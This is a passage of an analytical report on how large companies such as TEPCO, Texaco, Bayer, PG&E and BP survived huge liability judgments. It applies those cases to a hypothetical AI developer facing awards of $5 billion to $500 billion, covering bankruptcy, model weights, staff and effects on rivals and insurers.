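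More recently, solvent companies have tried to use bankruptcy without putting their main business through it. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, a large paper and building materials company, moved its asbestos liabilities into a new company called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy within months. Georgia-Pacific promised to fund what Bestwall owed, so claimants might still receive full payment. But the filing halted suits against Georgia-Pacific, and the case was still unresolved eight years later.

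### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear liability law makes a plant's operator strictly liable for accident damage without limit, whereas American law limits what the nuclear industry must pay. In 2011 a Japanese operator had to arrange only ¥120 billion (then about $1.5 billion) of financial security for each site.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). About 160,000 people left their homes. Private nuclear insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state paid ¥120 billion under separate cover it had sold TEPCO for those risks. Japanese law exempted operators from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government held that the exemption did not apply.

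TEPCO was worth about ¥3.4 trillion on the stock market just before the Fukushima accident, and its shares lost about 90% of their value within three months. In a liquidation, its bondholders, who were owed around ¥5 trillion and had legal priority, would have been paid before the victims. The government kept the company out of bankruptcy partly for this reason and partly because Tokyo needed electricity.

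The rescue worked through a new public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation:

1. The government gives the corporation special bonds, which it can exchange for cash when TEPCO needs money.
2. The corporation passes the cash to TEPCO as grants, and TEPCO pays the victims.
3. TEPCO and other nuclear operators repay the corporation through yearly contributions, which it passes on to the government.
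4. The government bears the interest on the money it borrows in the meantime.

In 2012 the corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half the votes. In 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, about seven times TEPCO's former market value.

| Cost | ¥ trillion | Planned source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 | TEPCO, other power companies and electricity customers |
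| Decontamination | 4.0 | Profit from selling the state's TEPCO shares |
| Storage of contaminated soil | 2.2 | Taxes |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 | TEPCO |

The original ¥120 billion would have paid for just over 1% of the compensation. Repayment is likely to take decades, and the other power companies can recover much of their share through electricity bills. Taxpayers will bear more if the state's TEPCO shares, which cost ¥1 trillion, earn less than the expected ¥4 trillion. The rescue let victims recover far more than they would have in a liquidation, but it also protected investors who had financed the plant. TEPCO's bondholders received what it owed them, and its shareholders lost most of their money but kept a stake in the company.

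Unlimited liability did not prevent the accident. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above its defences. Managers asked for more study instead of building a higher wall. The case shows that unlimited liability is not enough to ensure precautions when managers doubt the danger, although one case cannot show how much care operators would have taken under a cap.

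Personal liability did not cover the shortfall either. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, a sum no individual could have paid. An appeals court overturned the order in 2025.

### Do these cases apply to developers worth $1 trillion?

Nobody has measured how often companies leave others to bear the losses they cause, and the best-known cases make it look more common than it is because companies that pay their debts attract less study. There is good evidence that bankruptcy changes the behaviour of small firms in risky businesses, such as Texas drillers, but the evidence for subsidiaries of large groups is mixed. Asbestos and Fukushima show that large companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for, but they don't show that the owners had counted on leaving the rest to others.

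After a $10 billion accident, the owners of a developer worth $1.1 trillion would normally pay to keep the business, whereas a driller can walk away from 50 wells. The small-firm studies apply better to the start-ups that build products on the developer's models. Suppose a start-up with $5 million uses a model to control industrial equipment and causes a $500 million explosion. If the developer's contract makes the start-up responsible and a court finds no fault in the model, victims can collect 1% of their loss plus any insurance. The developer will have earned money from a dangerous use without bearing its risk, much as a manufacturer can by hiring a small contractor.

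The *Bestfoods* evidence is a closer match for Google, Meta and SpaceX. It suggests some danger that a group will spend less on precautions at a subsidiary whose debts it need not pay. But this effect was strongest among parent companies close to financial distress, and Google is not. A rich group also has a reputation to protect, and its customers may not care which subsidiary built a model.

The two disasters are better guides to how much a stand-alone developer could leave unpaid. If harm came to seven times the developer's value, as at Fukushima, a company worth $1.1 trillion would face costs of about $7.7 trillion. Victims could also go partly unpaid after much smaller harm if the accident destroyed investors' confidence. If the developer's shares fell as far as TEPCO's did, it would be worth about $110 billion, and victims awarded $200 billion might not recover the full amount even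 by taking over the business.

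## How did earlier companies and their rivals fare after very large judgments?

Texaco, Bayer, PG&E and BP each faced liabilities of $10 billion or more. All four survived, but Texaco and PG&E went through bankruptcy even though each reported more assets than debts. The time a company had to raise the cash mattered as much as the value of its assets.

### Texaco and the appeal bond

In January 1984 Pennzoil, a Texas oil company, agreed to buy three-sevenths of Getty Oil for about $110 a share. Texaco then bought Getty for $128 a share. Pennzoil sued Texaco in tort for inducing Getty to break the agreement, and on 19 November 1985 a Houston jury awarded Pennzoil $7.53 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages. The case concerned a lost deal rather than injuries to people, and Texaco had only one claimant to bargain with.

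The size of the award depended on how the jury measured the loss. Pennzoil argued that the deal would have given it about a billion barrels of oil reserves at $3.40 a barrel, while finding the same amount would cost $10.87 a barrel. The difference of $7.47 on 1.008 billion barrels comes to $7.53 billion. The loss on a $2.6 billion purchase would have been only about $400 million if measured by the $18 gap between the two share prices.

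A company that loses a trial can appeal, but the appeal doesn't automatically stop the winner from collecting. To stop that, the loser usually has to post an appeal bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the winner if the appeal fails. Texas required a bond for the whole judgment plus interest and costs. For Texaco that meant more than $13 billion, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in the case, published by FindLaw. If Texaco didn't post the bond, Pennzoil could register claims against its land anywhere in Texas and have state officials seize its property.

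Texaco had assets of nearly $35 billion and a net worth of $13.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Files for Bankruptcy Relief*. But it could not turn its oilfields and refineries into cash within weeks, and no insurer or bank would guarantee a $13 billion appeal bond for one company. Suppliers stopped selling it crude oil on the usual terms, and lenders became reluctant to lend to it. A federal judge cut the bond to $1 billion, but on 6 April 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that he should have left the matter to the Texas courts. Two days later a group of banks cut off Texaco's main short-term credit. On 12 April it filed for bankruptcy, the largest company to have done so at that time.

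Texaco's bankruptcy filing stopped Pennzoil from collecting, which is what Texaco had needed the bond for, and made Pennzoil an unsecured creditor. Texaco kept most of its operating subsidiaries out of bankruptcy and suspended interest and dividend payments so that cash could build up. Pennzoil's shares fell 17% the next day and Texaco's fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Value of Texaco, Pennzoil Stocks Falls $1.5 Billion*.

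Before the filing, Pennzoil proposed a settlement of $4 billion to $5 billion, and Texaco refused to go above $2 billion. They later agreed on $3 billion, or 27% of the $11.1 billion judgment. Texaco paid in April 1988 and left bankruptcy after 361 days, according to Time. Its shares had risen from about $28 just after the filing to $49, but its managers were not yet secure. Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Payoff Is Final Chapter in 4-Year Clash* reported that the investor Carl Icahn held 14.8% of the company and wanted it sold.

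In *The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress*, Cutler and Summers (1988) tracked Texaco's and Pennzoil's share prices during the companies' dispute. They found that Pennzoil's shareholders gained only one-sixth of what Texaco's lost, and the other five-sixths went to neither group. About two-thirds of that missing value returned when the companies settled, so the unresolved dispute, rather than the payment itself, caused much of the damage.

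The missing value exceeded most estimates of the legal costs. Cutler and Summers suggest that the dispute may have disrupted Texaco's business. Investors may also have doubted that Pennzoil would collect the money or spend it well. The exact ratio is less certain than the finding that Texaco lost more than Pennzoil gained, because the summary of a reprinted version, *The costs of conflict resolution and financial distress* (2009), gives Pennzoil's gain as about 40 cents for each dollar Texaco lost.

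Texas now limits the security for an appeal to half the losing company's net worth or $25 million, whichever is less. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled that this limit applies to each defendant separately, as Carrington Coleman's *$25-Million Supersedeas Cap Applies Per Judgment Debtor, Not Per Judgment* (2026) explains. Under this limit, Texaco would have needed $25 million in security instead of $13 billion. Forty-one states have passed some limit on appeal bonds since 2000, according to *The Applicability of State Appeal Bond Caps*. These laws make a forced bankruptcy less likely, but they leave the winner with little protection if the defendant's finances collapse during the appeal.

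### Bayer and Roundup

Bayer, a German maker of medicines and farm chemicals, bought Monsanto for $63 billion in June 2018. Two months later a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who blamed Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. Bayer's shares fell by about a tenth on the next trading day, cutting its market value by roughly €9 billion. The loss was some 35 times the award because thousands of other people were making similar claims.

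Judges later reduced the first three awards, mainly by cutting punitive damages.

| Claimant | Jury's award | Final award | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewayne Johnson, 2018 | $289 million | $20.5 million | 7% |
| Edwin Hardeman, 2019 | $80 million | $25 million | 31% |
| Alva and Alberta Pilliod, 2019 | $2,055 million | $87 million | 4% |

The three final awards totaled about $133 million, but the number of claims still made the litigation very expensive. Bayer paid about $10 billion to settle most of the suits pending in 2020 but did not reach a deal on future ones. By February 2026 it faced about 65,000 claimants, according to Reuters' *Bayer proposes $7.25 billion plan to settle Roundup cancer cases* (2026). A Georgia jury had also awarded one claimant $2.1 billion.

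Bayer's shares fell from about €93 just before the Johnson verdict to less than €20 in late 2024. Lawsuits were only part of the reason. A promising heart drug also failed in a large trial in 2023, the patents on Bayer's best-selling medicine were running out, and its farming business was weak. By early November 2026 the shares had recovered to about €50, according to dpa-AFX's *Bayer Posts Narrower Loss In Q3; Improves Full-year Outlook* (2026).

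Two events in 2026 reduced the uncertainty. In February, Bayer proposed paying up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years to settle current and future claims. The deal covers people exposed to Roundup before 17 February 2026 who have non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a blood cancer) or are diagnosed with it within 16 years of the agreement taking effect. A Missouri court gave final approval in November, though an appeal would pause further payments, according to dpa-AFX's *Court Approves Roundup Settlement As Bayers Advances Strategy To Contain Litigation* (2026).

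On 25 June the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in a separate case brought by John Durnell, who had won $1.25 million. Under the ruling, nobody can sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the federal environmental regulator approved the pesticide's label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Such claims make up the vast majority of the Roundup litigation, according to High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said in dissent that the ruling left Durnell "without a remedy", News From The States reported. Claims on other grounds can continue, but in October Bayer won a trial in St. Louis against three women with cancer (Claims Journal, *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms*, 2026).

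Both sides had negotiated the settlement without knowing how the Supreme Court would rule. Bayer limited what it would owe if it lost, and the claimants made sure they would be paid even if Bayer won. Western Ag Network's *SCOTUS Blocks State Lawsuits Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that the claimants' lawyer, Christopher Seeger, made this point after the ruling. The money would average about $112,000 for each of the 65,000 existing claimants, but they must share it with people who fall ill later.

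Bayer could pay because it had other businesses and time. It arranged an $8 billion loan facility (Fox Business, *Bayer proposes $7.25B plan to settle Roundup cancer lawsuits*, 2026). In November it expected its operations to earn about €10 billion in 2026 before interest, tax and depreciation. Even so, it expected to spend €0.5 billion to €1.5 billion more cash than it took in, and its net debt was expected to reach €28 billion to €29 billion (Ridder, *Bayer überrascht mit starkem Gewinnwachstum im Pharmageschäft*, 2026).

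The lawsuits also changed what Bayer sold. In 2023 it began replacing glyphosate, Roundup's main ingredient, in its American home and garden products, saying it wanted to reduce lawsuits, not to make the products safer. Farmers could still buy glyphosate. The American regulator says glyphosate doesn't cause cancer, while a World Health Organization agency classifies it as probably carcinogenic, so whether the change prevented any illness remains disputed.

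### PG&E and the wildfire fund

PG&E supplies electricity and gas to much of northern and central California. The state's courts hold a utility strictly liable for property its equipment burns. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E power line and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E had about $1.4 billion of insurance for that fire. It estimated that its liabilities for fires in 2017 and 2018 could exceed $30 billion.

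PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, before any trial over the Camp Fire. It reported about $71 billion in assets and $52 billion in debts, but most of its property was power lines and pipes that it could not easily sell. Rating agencies had just downgraded its debt, which made borrowing harder and forced it to post more collateral. Its shares had fallen from about $70 in September 2017 to less than $10.

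The reorganisation plan set aside $25.5 billion for the fires.

| Recipients | Stated value | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers and investors who had bought their claims | $11 billion | Cash |
| A trust for individual victims | $13.5 billion | Half cash, half PG&E shares |
| Local governments and other public bodies | $1 billion | Cash |

PG&E's bankruptcy plan valued the 477 million shares in the victims' trust at $6.75 billion, but they were worth about $4.3 billion at the market price of roughly $9 when the company left bankruptcy in July 2020. The trust sold the shares in stages at higher prices, finishing in December 2023. By late 2024 it was paying about 70% of the approved value of each claim. Until the trust had sold its shares, another large PG&E fire could have reduced the compensation for victims of earlier ones.

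PG&E's bondholders fared better than the fire victims, although many of them had the same legal priority. They kept their bonds or received new ones for essentially the full amount. PG&E's old shareholders also kept part of the company, though their stake shrank to about a quarter because it issued so many new shares. Victims would normally have been paid ahead of shareholders, but they had voted to treat the cash and shares as full payment, partly because a longer bankruptcy could have delayed their money.

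PG&E was also in a hurry to leave bankruptcy because it could join California's $21 billion wildfire fund, created in July 2019, only if the court approved its plan by 30 June 2020. Shareholders of the three largest utilities provide half the money, and customers provide the other half through their bills. In most years a utility must cover the first $1 billion of claims with insurance or its own money, and the fund pays the rest. If regulators decide that the utility acted unreasonably, it must repay the fund, up to a limit that depends on the size of its network.

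Suppose a fire causes $6 billion of claims and the utility's repayment limit is $4 billion. Its insurers pay the first $1 billion and the fund pays the other $5 billion. The utility repays nothing if it was careful, but if it was careless it repays $4 billion and the fund loses $1 billion. The limit does not apply if the utility consciously disregarded safety. Victims can get paid without waiting for bankruptcy proceedings, but a careless utility has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit. California tries to offset this by inspecting utilities' safety plans and making it easier for those with a safety certificate to show that they acted reasonably.

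In January 2025 the Eaton Fire destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles, in territory served by Southern California Edison. The expected claims from this one fire threatened to use up most of the shared fund, and that September the state approved up to $18 billion more, with the cost again split between utilities and customers.

### BP and Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a leak from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted nearly three months. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required BP to pay the full cost of the clean-up but limited its liability for other economic and environmental damage to $75 million. By early 2018 BP estimated its total cost at about $65 billion.

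BP chose not to rely on the cap. The cap would not have applied if BP had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and a judge later ruled that it had been grossly negligent. The cap also did not cover criminal penalties or the fines for each barrel spilled. BP also needed the government's permission to keep drilling in American waters. In June 2010, after talks at the White House, it agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund.

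Insurance covered very little of BP's costs. BP relied on its captive insurer, which had a limit of $700 million. BP also made a claim on policies held by Transocean, the rig's owner, which provided $750 million of cover, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that they did not cover BP's liability for the oil leak. BP's partners contributed more, including $4 billion from Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well.

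BP raised most of the money from operations and from selling about $38 billion of assets. It suspended its dividend for three quarters and paid the $20 billion into the fund over several years. Its 2016 settlement with the federal government and five states, worth up to $20.8 billion, spread most of the payments over about 15 years. BP's American-listed shares fell 55% between the explosion and late June 2010, then recovered about half the loss by the end of the year. Taxpayers also bore part of the cost, because BP recorded about $13 billion of tax relief on its 2010 charge of $41 billion.

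Frank Heflin and Dana Wallace found in *The BP Oil Spill* (2017) that other companies drilling off the American coast also lost market value after the accident, though those that had published more about their environmental precautions lost less. Investors may have expected heavier liability, but they were also reacting to the government's suspension of deepwater drilling from May to October 2010. Even rivals with perfect safety records had to stop their rigs, so these losses do not measure the effect of liability alone.

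Insurance also became more expensive for BP's rivals after its accident. The rating agency Moody's reported in June 2010 that premiums had risen by up to 50% for deepwater rigs and by 15% to 25% for rigs in shallow water. Four large oil companies, led by ExxonMobil, committed $1 billion to equipment for containing future leaks. They might not have done so without regulators' demand that companies prove they could contain a leak before being allowed to drill.

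### Why headline verdicts overstate payments

The verdicts that make the news are often the ones appeal courts are most likely to reduce. The Georgia verdict against Bayer included about $65 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages, roughly 31 times as much. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times compensation will be constitutional. With punitive damages at nine times compensation, the Georgia verdict would total about $650 million. In the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill case, the punitive award fell from $5 billion in 1994 to about $500 million in 2008.

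A defendant can also win outright on appeal or settle while the result is uncertain. Suppose a company appeals a $10 billion verdict, with a 40% chance of owing nothing and a 60% chance of having the award cut to $5 billion. The expected payment is $3 billion. If payment is four years away and money earns 5% a year, that is worth about $2.5 billion today. If the company can deduct the payment from profits taxed at 21%, the cost falls to just under $2 billion. The company might therefore refuse to settle for $3 billion, even though the verdict was for $10 billion.

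Paying in instalments can make a settlement look larger than it is, too. Equal yearly payments totalling $7.25 billion over 21 years would be worth about $4.4 billion today at 5% interest. Bayer's deal is worth more than that because its largest payments come early. Fines can also be far below their legal maximum. BP faced up to $13.7 billion in civil penalties under federal water pollution law and paid $5.5 billion.

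However, when many more claims follow a verdict, the company can end up paying far more than that verdict awarded. Johnson eventually won $20.5 million, but Bayer has since paid or promised more than $17 billion to other Roundup claimants. BP's original $20 billion fund covered less than a third of its eventual cost. So although a large punitive award to one person is likely to shrink, the total for a widespread injury can keep growing after the first settlement.

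### Cash, repeated claims and rivals

The table compares how each company raised money and what happened afterwards.

| Company | Main sources of cash | Later claims | Effects on similar companies | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texaco | Business income saved during bankruptcy | None from the lost deal | Little reason to expect any | Texas later limited appeal bonds |
| Bayer | Business income and loans | Tens of thousands after the 2020 settlement | Protection from similar suits over labels | Georgia and North Dakota limited suits over pesticide warnings |
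| PG&E | New shares and borrowing | More with each new fire | A shared fund with shared losses | California created the wildfire fund |
| BP | Business income and asset sales | Many, but all from one spill | A drilling suspension and dearer insurance | Congress left the damages cap in place |

A company that can choose when to pay is much less likely to go bankrupt. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has $3 billion in cash and earns $4 billion a year. It could pay a $10 billion judgment over several years, but might have to file for bankruptcy if the whole sum were due within a month. BP negotiated a schedule it could afford. Texaco could not, because Pennzoil could threaten to seize Texaco's property and so had a strong bargaining position.

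Bankruptcy helps most when the company has stopped causing the harm. Texaco's settlement ended its dispute, but PG&E still had to run power lines through dry forests after 2020, and its reorganisation did not protect it from claims for later fires. Bayer also inherited claims over other Monsanto products. In 2026 it settled eight remaining judgments over chemicals called PCBs at a school in Washington state, according to Chemical Processing's *Bayer's $7.25B Class Action Settlement Resolves Monsanto Glyphosate Cases*.

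A company can gain customers when a competitor gets into trouble, but it may lose more than it gains if investors and regulators think it has the same fault. A shared fund that keeps one utility solvent can also pass some of that utility's losses to the shareholders and customers of another. PG&E's shares, for example, fell by more than a tenth in the weeks after the Eaton Fire, although the fire was far outside its territory.

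Legislators responded most generously when they wanted the company to keep operating. California needed PG&E's electricity, so it made it easier for utilities to survive future claims. After the BP spill, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the $75 million cap on damages, but the bill never passed the Senate. Regulators later raised the cap to about $134 million to account for inflation. Because BP decided to pay voluntarily, the cap mattered less to the people harmed by that spill, but a smaller driller could still rely on it.

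## What would a very large judgment do to an AI developer and to the sector?

In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy. Observers believe it is the largest commercial verdict in US history before adjusting for inflation (Salvatore, *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss*, 2026). Meta had made more profit than that in the first three months of the year, and its shares hardly moved (ABC Money, *Meta Ordered to Pay $25bn Penalty in New Mexico Privacy Case*, 2026). No stand-alone AI developer has faced a judgment of that size, so the analysis below depends on stated assumptions and is not a forecast.

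### Three awards against one developer

A hypothetical stand-alone developer with finances resembling Anthropic's has $130 billion in cash, $1 billion of liability insurance and $900 billion of computing commitments, with $70 billion of those commitments due within a year. In this scenario, a court orders it to pay $5 billion, $50 billion or $500 billion during that year, and its insurers pay their full $1 billion. Its remaining cash at the end of the year depends on how much of the $70 billion it can pay from customer revenue after covering wages and other running costs.

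| Award | Customers' money covers all $70 billion | Covers half | Covers none |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $126 billion left | $91 billion left | $56 billion left |
| $50 billion | $81 billion left | $46 billion left | $11 billion left |
| $500 billion | $369 billion short | $404 billion short | $439 billion short |

The developer can pay $5 billion easily. It can also pay $50 billion, but if its customers leave, it will have only $11 billion for the next year's computing bills. It can't pay $500 billion from its cash in any of these cases, and the insurance makes almost no difference.

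A company with enough cash for the year can still be insolvent if its debts exceed the value of its assets. The developer receives computing in return for its $900 billion of commitments, so they are not in themselves a loss. But if the market price of computing fell by 30%, it would have promised $900 billion for computing worth $630 billion. That $270 billion difference is larger than five awards of $50 billion, ignoring the years the developer has to pay. An accident that led to a large award could also frighten customers away from AI and lower the price of computing, so the developer could face both losses at once.

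Solvency also depends on what the business is worth after the accident. If the developer, including its cash, is still worth $800 billion before subtracting the award, a $500 billion award leaves its owners with $300 billion, so they have good reason to find the money. If it is worth only $400 billion, it owes more than it has, but being allowed to pay over time could make it just solvent. Ten yearly payments of $50 billion, without added interest, would cost about $386 billion in today's money at a 5% interest rate.

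### From the verdict to the payment

The judge may reduce the award before the developer pays anything. In November 2026 a Delaware court cut a $23.3 million verdict for the software company C3.ai to $1.5 million because the original figure compensated it twice, according to Schliep (2026), in *Cummins' $23M AI Trade Secrets Verdict Reduced To $1.5M*. Judges have even more discretion over penalties set by statute. In Meta's case the jury found 43.9 million violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of $219.5 billion. New Mexico asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta argued for a limit of about $3.4 billion. The judge's figure comes to about $570 a violation. If most of the invented developer's $500 billion were penalties or punitive damages, a judge might reduce the total to a sum the company could pay. Compensation for proven injuries and property damage is much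 harder to reduce.

An appeal delays payment, but interest can make the delay expensive. New Mexico charges Meta 15% a year. At that rate, without compounding, a $50 billion judgment would grow to $72.5 billion over a three-year appeal. The developer may also need an appeal bond. In a state with no limit on the size of appeal bonds, it might have to pledge $50 billion or more of its cash to the guarantor, and no guarantor would cover $500 billion.

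Meanwhile, American accounting rules require the developer to record a loss once the loss is probable and the developer can reasonably estimate it. If the likely cost is a range and no figure in it is a better estimate than the others, the developer records the lowest. For example, if its lawyers expect the $50 billion award to end up between $10 billion and $30 billion, the developer might record $10 billion and describe the possible further loss in a note. This accounting reserve reduces its reported profit and net worth, but doesn't set any cash aside for victims.

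Whether the developer can raise new money depends on what it would be worth after paying the award. If it is worth $800 billion before a $500 billion award, it could sell $400 billion of new shares, and the buyers would own 57% of a company worth $700 billion. Their shares would be worth what they paid, but the sale would be about five times the size of Anthropic's record flotation. If the developer is worth only $400 billion before the award, a buyer who put in $100 billion would bring its assets up to what it owes, leaving nothing for shareholders. Economists call this problem debt overhang, and nobody would invest until a settlement or a bankruptcy had reduced the debt.

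Using figures from mid-2025, Trout examined how AI companies would cope with a sudden $20 billion liability. He thought it could bankrupt many start-ups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more capital if it did not scare off their investors. Anthropic now has more than six times that amount in cash, but his point about investors still applies to larger awards.

A developer can become unable to afford an award it could otherwise pay if its lenders demand early repayment. Loan agreements often allow this if the borrower's net worth falls below an agreed level or the borrower leaves a large judgment unpaid for, say, 60 days. A default on one loan commonly counts as a default on others. Suppose the developer also owes lenders $50 billion. If they demand it back just after the developer pays a $50 billion award, its $131 billion of cash and insurance falls to $31 billion, less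 than half of the year's computing commitments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's related warning that fixed computing costs could raise its risk of default if growth slowed. Lenders might waive their rights for a fee, since they could lose more in a bankruptcy.

### Model weights, computing contracts and staff in bankruptcy

A developer that could not raise the money to pay the judgment would probably file for reorganisation. Its managers would usually stay in charge under the court's supervision while creditors negotiated a plan. Such a case has almost no precedent. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes that the 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai mostly concerned alleged fraud and did little to settle what happens to AI assets.

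The developer's most valuable property would be its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. A court can approve a sale of a bankrupt company's property free of most claims against the company, so a buyer could acquire the weights without owing the $500 billion judgment. But the buyer would be liable for harm it later caused with the weights. If running the model infringed copyright, the buyer could be sued for continuing to run it.

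The weights may be of limited use without the data, software and patents that the developer licenses from others. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep a non-exclusive licence when the owner objects. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the federal appeals courts covering Delaware and California bar a company from keeping a licence that it would have no right to transfer, even if it doesn't plan to transfer it. The appeals court covering Texas lets the company keep the licence unless it intends to transfer it. Where a developer files for bankruptcy could therefore decide whether it can keep running its own models. Baker Donelson, another law firm, warns that some AI assets may also need a regulator's clearance before a sale.

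A customer that licenses intellectual property from a bankrupt owner can keep many of its rights if it keeps paying royalties, according to ABI, an association of insolvency professionals. That could help a business that runs a licensed copy of the model on its own computers. A business that sends questions to the developer's servers is probably buying a service, which would not give it those rights.

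The court could let the developer keep the computing contracts it needed and abandon the rest. To keep a contract, the developer would have to make up missed payments and show that it could make future ones. The threat of abandoning a contract would also help it bargain for a lower price, since abandonment would leave the supplier with an unsecured claim. If prices had risen since the developer signed, however, it would want to keep all its contracts.

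No court can order the staff to stay. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Trout recalls that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The bankrupt developer's shares, often a large part of its employees' pay, would be worth little. But replacing that incentive need not cost much. thezvi puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300 people, and paying $1 million to each employee in a workforce of that size would cost about $5.3 billion. Bankruptcy law limits the use of such payments for senior managers, so they might have to rely on shares in the reorganised company.

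### Why the models might stay in use

Creditors would usually collect more if the models kept running. The developer has already paid to train them, so a new owner needs only enough revenue to cover the cost of running them. The table continues the $500 billion example, assuming that the business is worth $250 billion to a new owner but its property would sell for only $50 billion if it closed. If it closed, the developer would also abandon more computing contracts, which would add to the suppliers' claims. The figures leave out other debts and the cost of the bankruptcy.

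| | Business continues | Business closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| Value of everything else | $250 billion | $50 billion |
| Suppliers' claims for abandoned contracts | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Victims' recovery, including insurance | $318 billion | $113 billion |

Victims recover 64 cents on the dollar if the business continues and 23 cents if it closes. They might receive much of their compensation as shares, as PG&E's fire victims did. A victims' trust would then depend on the developer's profits to pay compensation, which would give it a financial interest in the developer continuing to sell the model that caused the harm.

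Large technology groups would be likely buyers. They already buy smaller assets from bankrupt companies to improve their models. For example, Google won an auction for Spirit Airlines' data in August 2026 with a $10 million bid, according to Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*. Competition authorities might object to Google buying a rival developer, and the government could block a foreign buyer on security grounds.

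New owners might also remove the developer's safeguards against commercial pressure. A reorganisation can cancel the old shares, including special shares like those through which Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust exercise control. Creditors who wanted their money quickly would have little reason to recreate such arrangements. Bankruptcy would not itself make the model safer, though a richer owner would have more to lose from another accident and might therefore take more care.

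### How one judgment could affect other developers

A jury's award binds only the parties to the case. If jurors punish a developer for releasing a model against its own testers' advice, a rival that followed its testers' advice faces little new risk. But a ruling on a question of law can affect every developer. If a state's highest court decides that chatbots are products, for example, every company offering one in that state faces strict liability for defects.

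A very large judgment against one AI developer could raise its rivals' expected legal costs, especially if it removed a defence they also rely on. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each year of facing a $10 billion suit and a 20% chance of losing it, for an expected cost of $200 million a year. An award based on the first developer's own conduct might raise the chance of losing to 25% and the expected cost to $250 million. A ruling that removed the rival's main defence might raise them to 60% and $600 million. Rivals may prefer that the first developer settle, because settlements create no binding precedent. Trout recounts that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor. Damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge in court, and they settled under pressure from other nuclear operators.

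Olson (2026) argues in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that AI companies should worry about Meta's losses because they lack the legal protections that shielded internet platforms for decades. But a privacy penalty under one state's law is a poor guide to how courts would treat AI companies. Meta's share price changed little, but a strong earnings report may have offset the bad news, so the small change doesn't show that investors dismissed the risk.

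A large judgment could also lead insurers to withdraw cover. Developers would lose little directly, because they have so little cover already, but they would lose more if their customers lost cover. Suppose a rival that was not sued earns $60 billion a year from businesses, and a tenth of that revenue disappears because customers' insurers exclude AI. The rival would lose $6 billion a year, which is more than the smallest award in the example.

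State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to CSIS, which argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. It compares AI with shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, where the loss of war-risk cover in March 2026 helped to keep ships away. The comparison probably overstates the danger to developers, because many businesses might go on using AI for routine work without cover, whereas an uninsured shipowner faces an immediate chance of losing a ship and may not be allowed to dock.

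Specialist insurance could fill some of the gap, but it might slow the adoption of new models. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a model the customer has declared in advance. A business with such a policy would have to check with its insurer before switching to a newer model.

Shared suppliers and investors could spread the loss further. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a supplier lost a customer of that size and could resell the capacity only at 70% of the price, it would lose about $11 billion a year. SpaceX could probably bear that, but smaller cloud companies might not, and thezvi reports that two of them, Nscale and Lambda, expect up to $86 billion from Anthropic.

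If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose both as a supplier and as an investor. According to accounts that capefearadvisors analysed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent directly on providing its services. The newsletter also notes that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon would lose such gains on paper but no cash. Rival developers might benefit from a competitor's bankruptcy, because they could hire its staff and rent its computing capacity cheaply. But they would pay more for new capital if investors decided that the whole sector was too risky.

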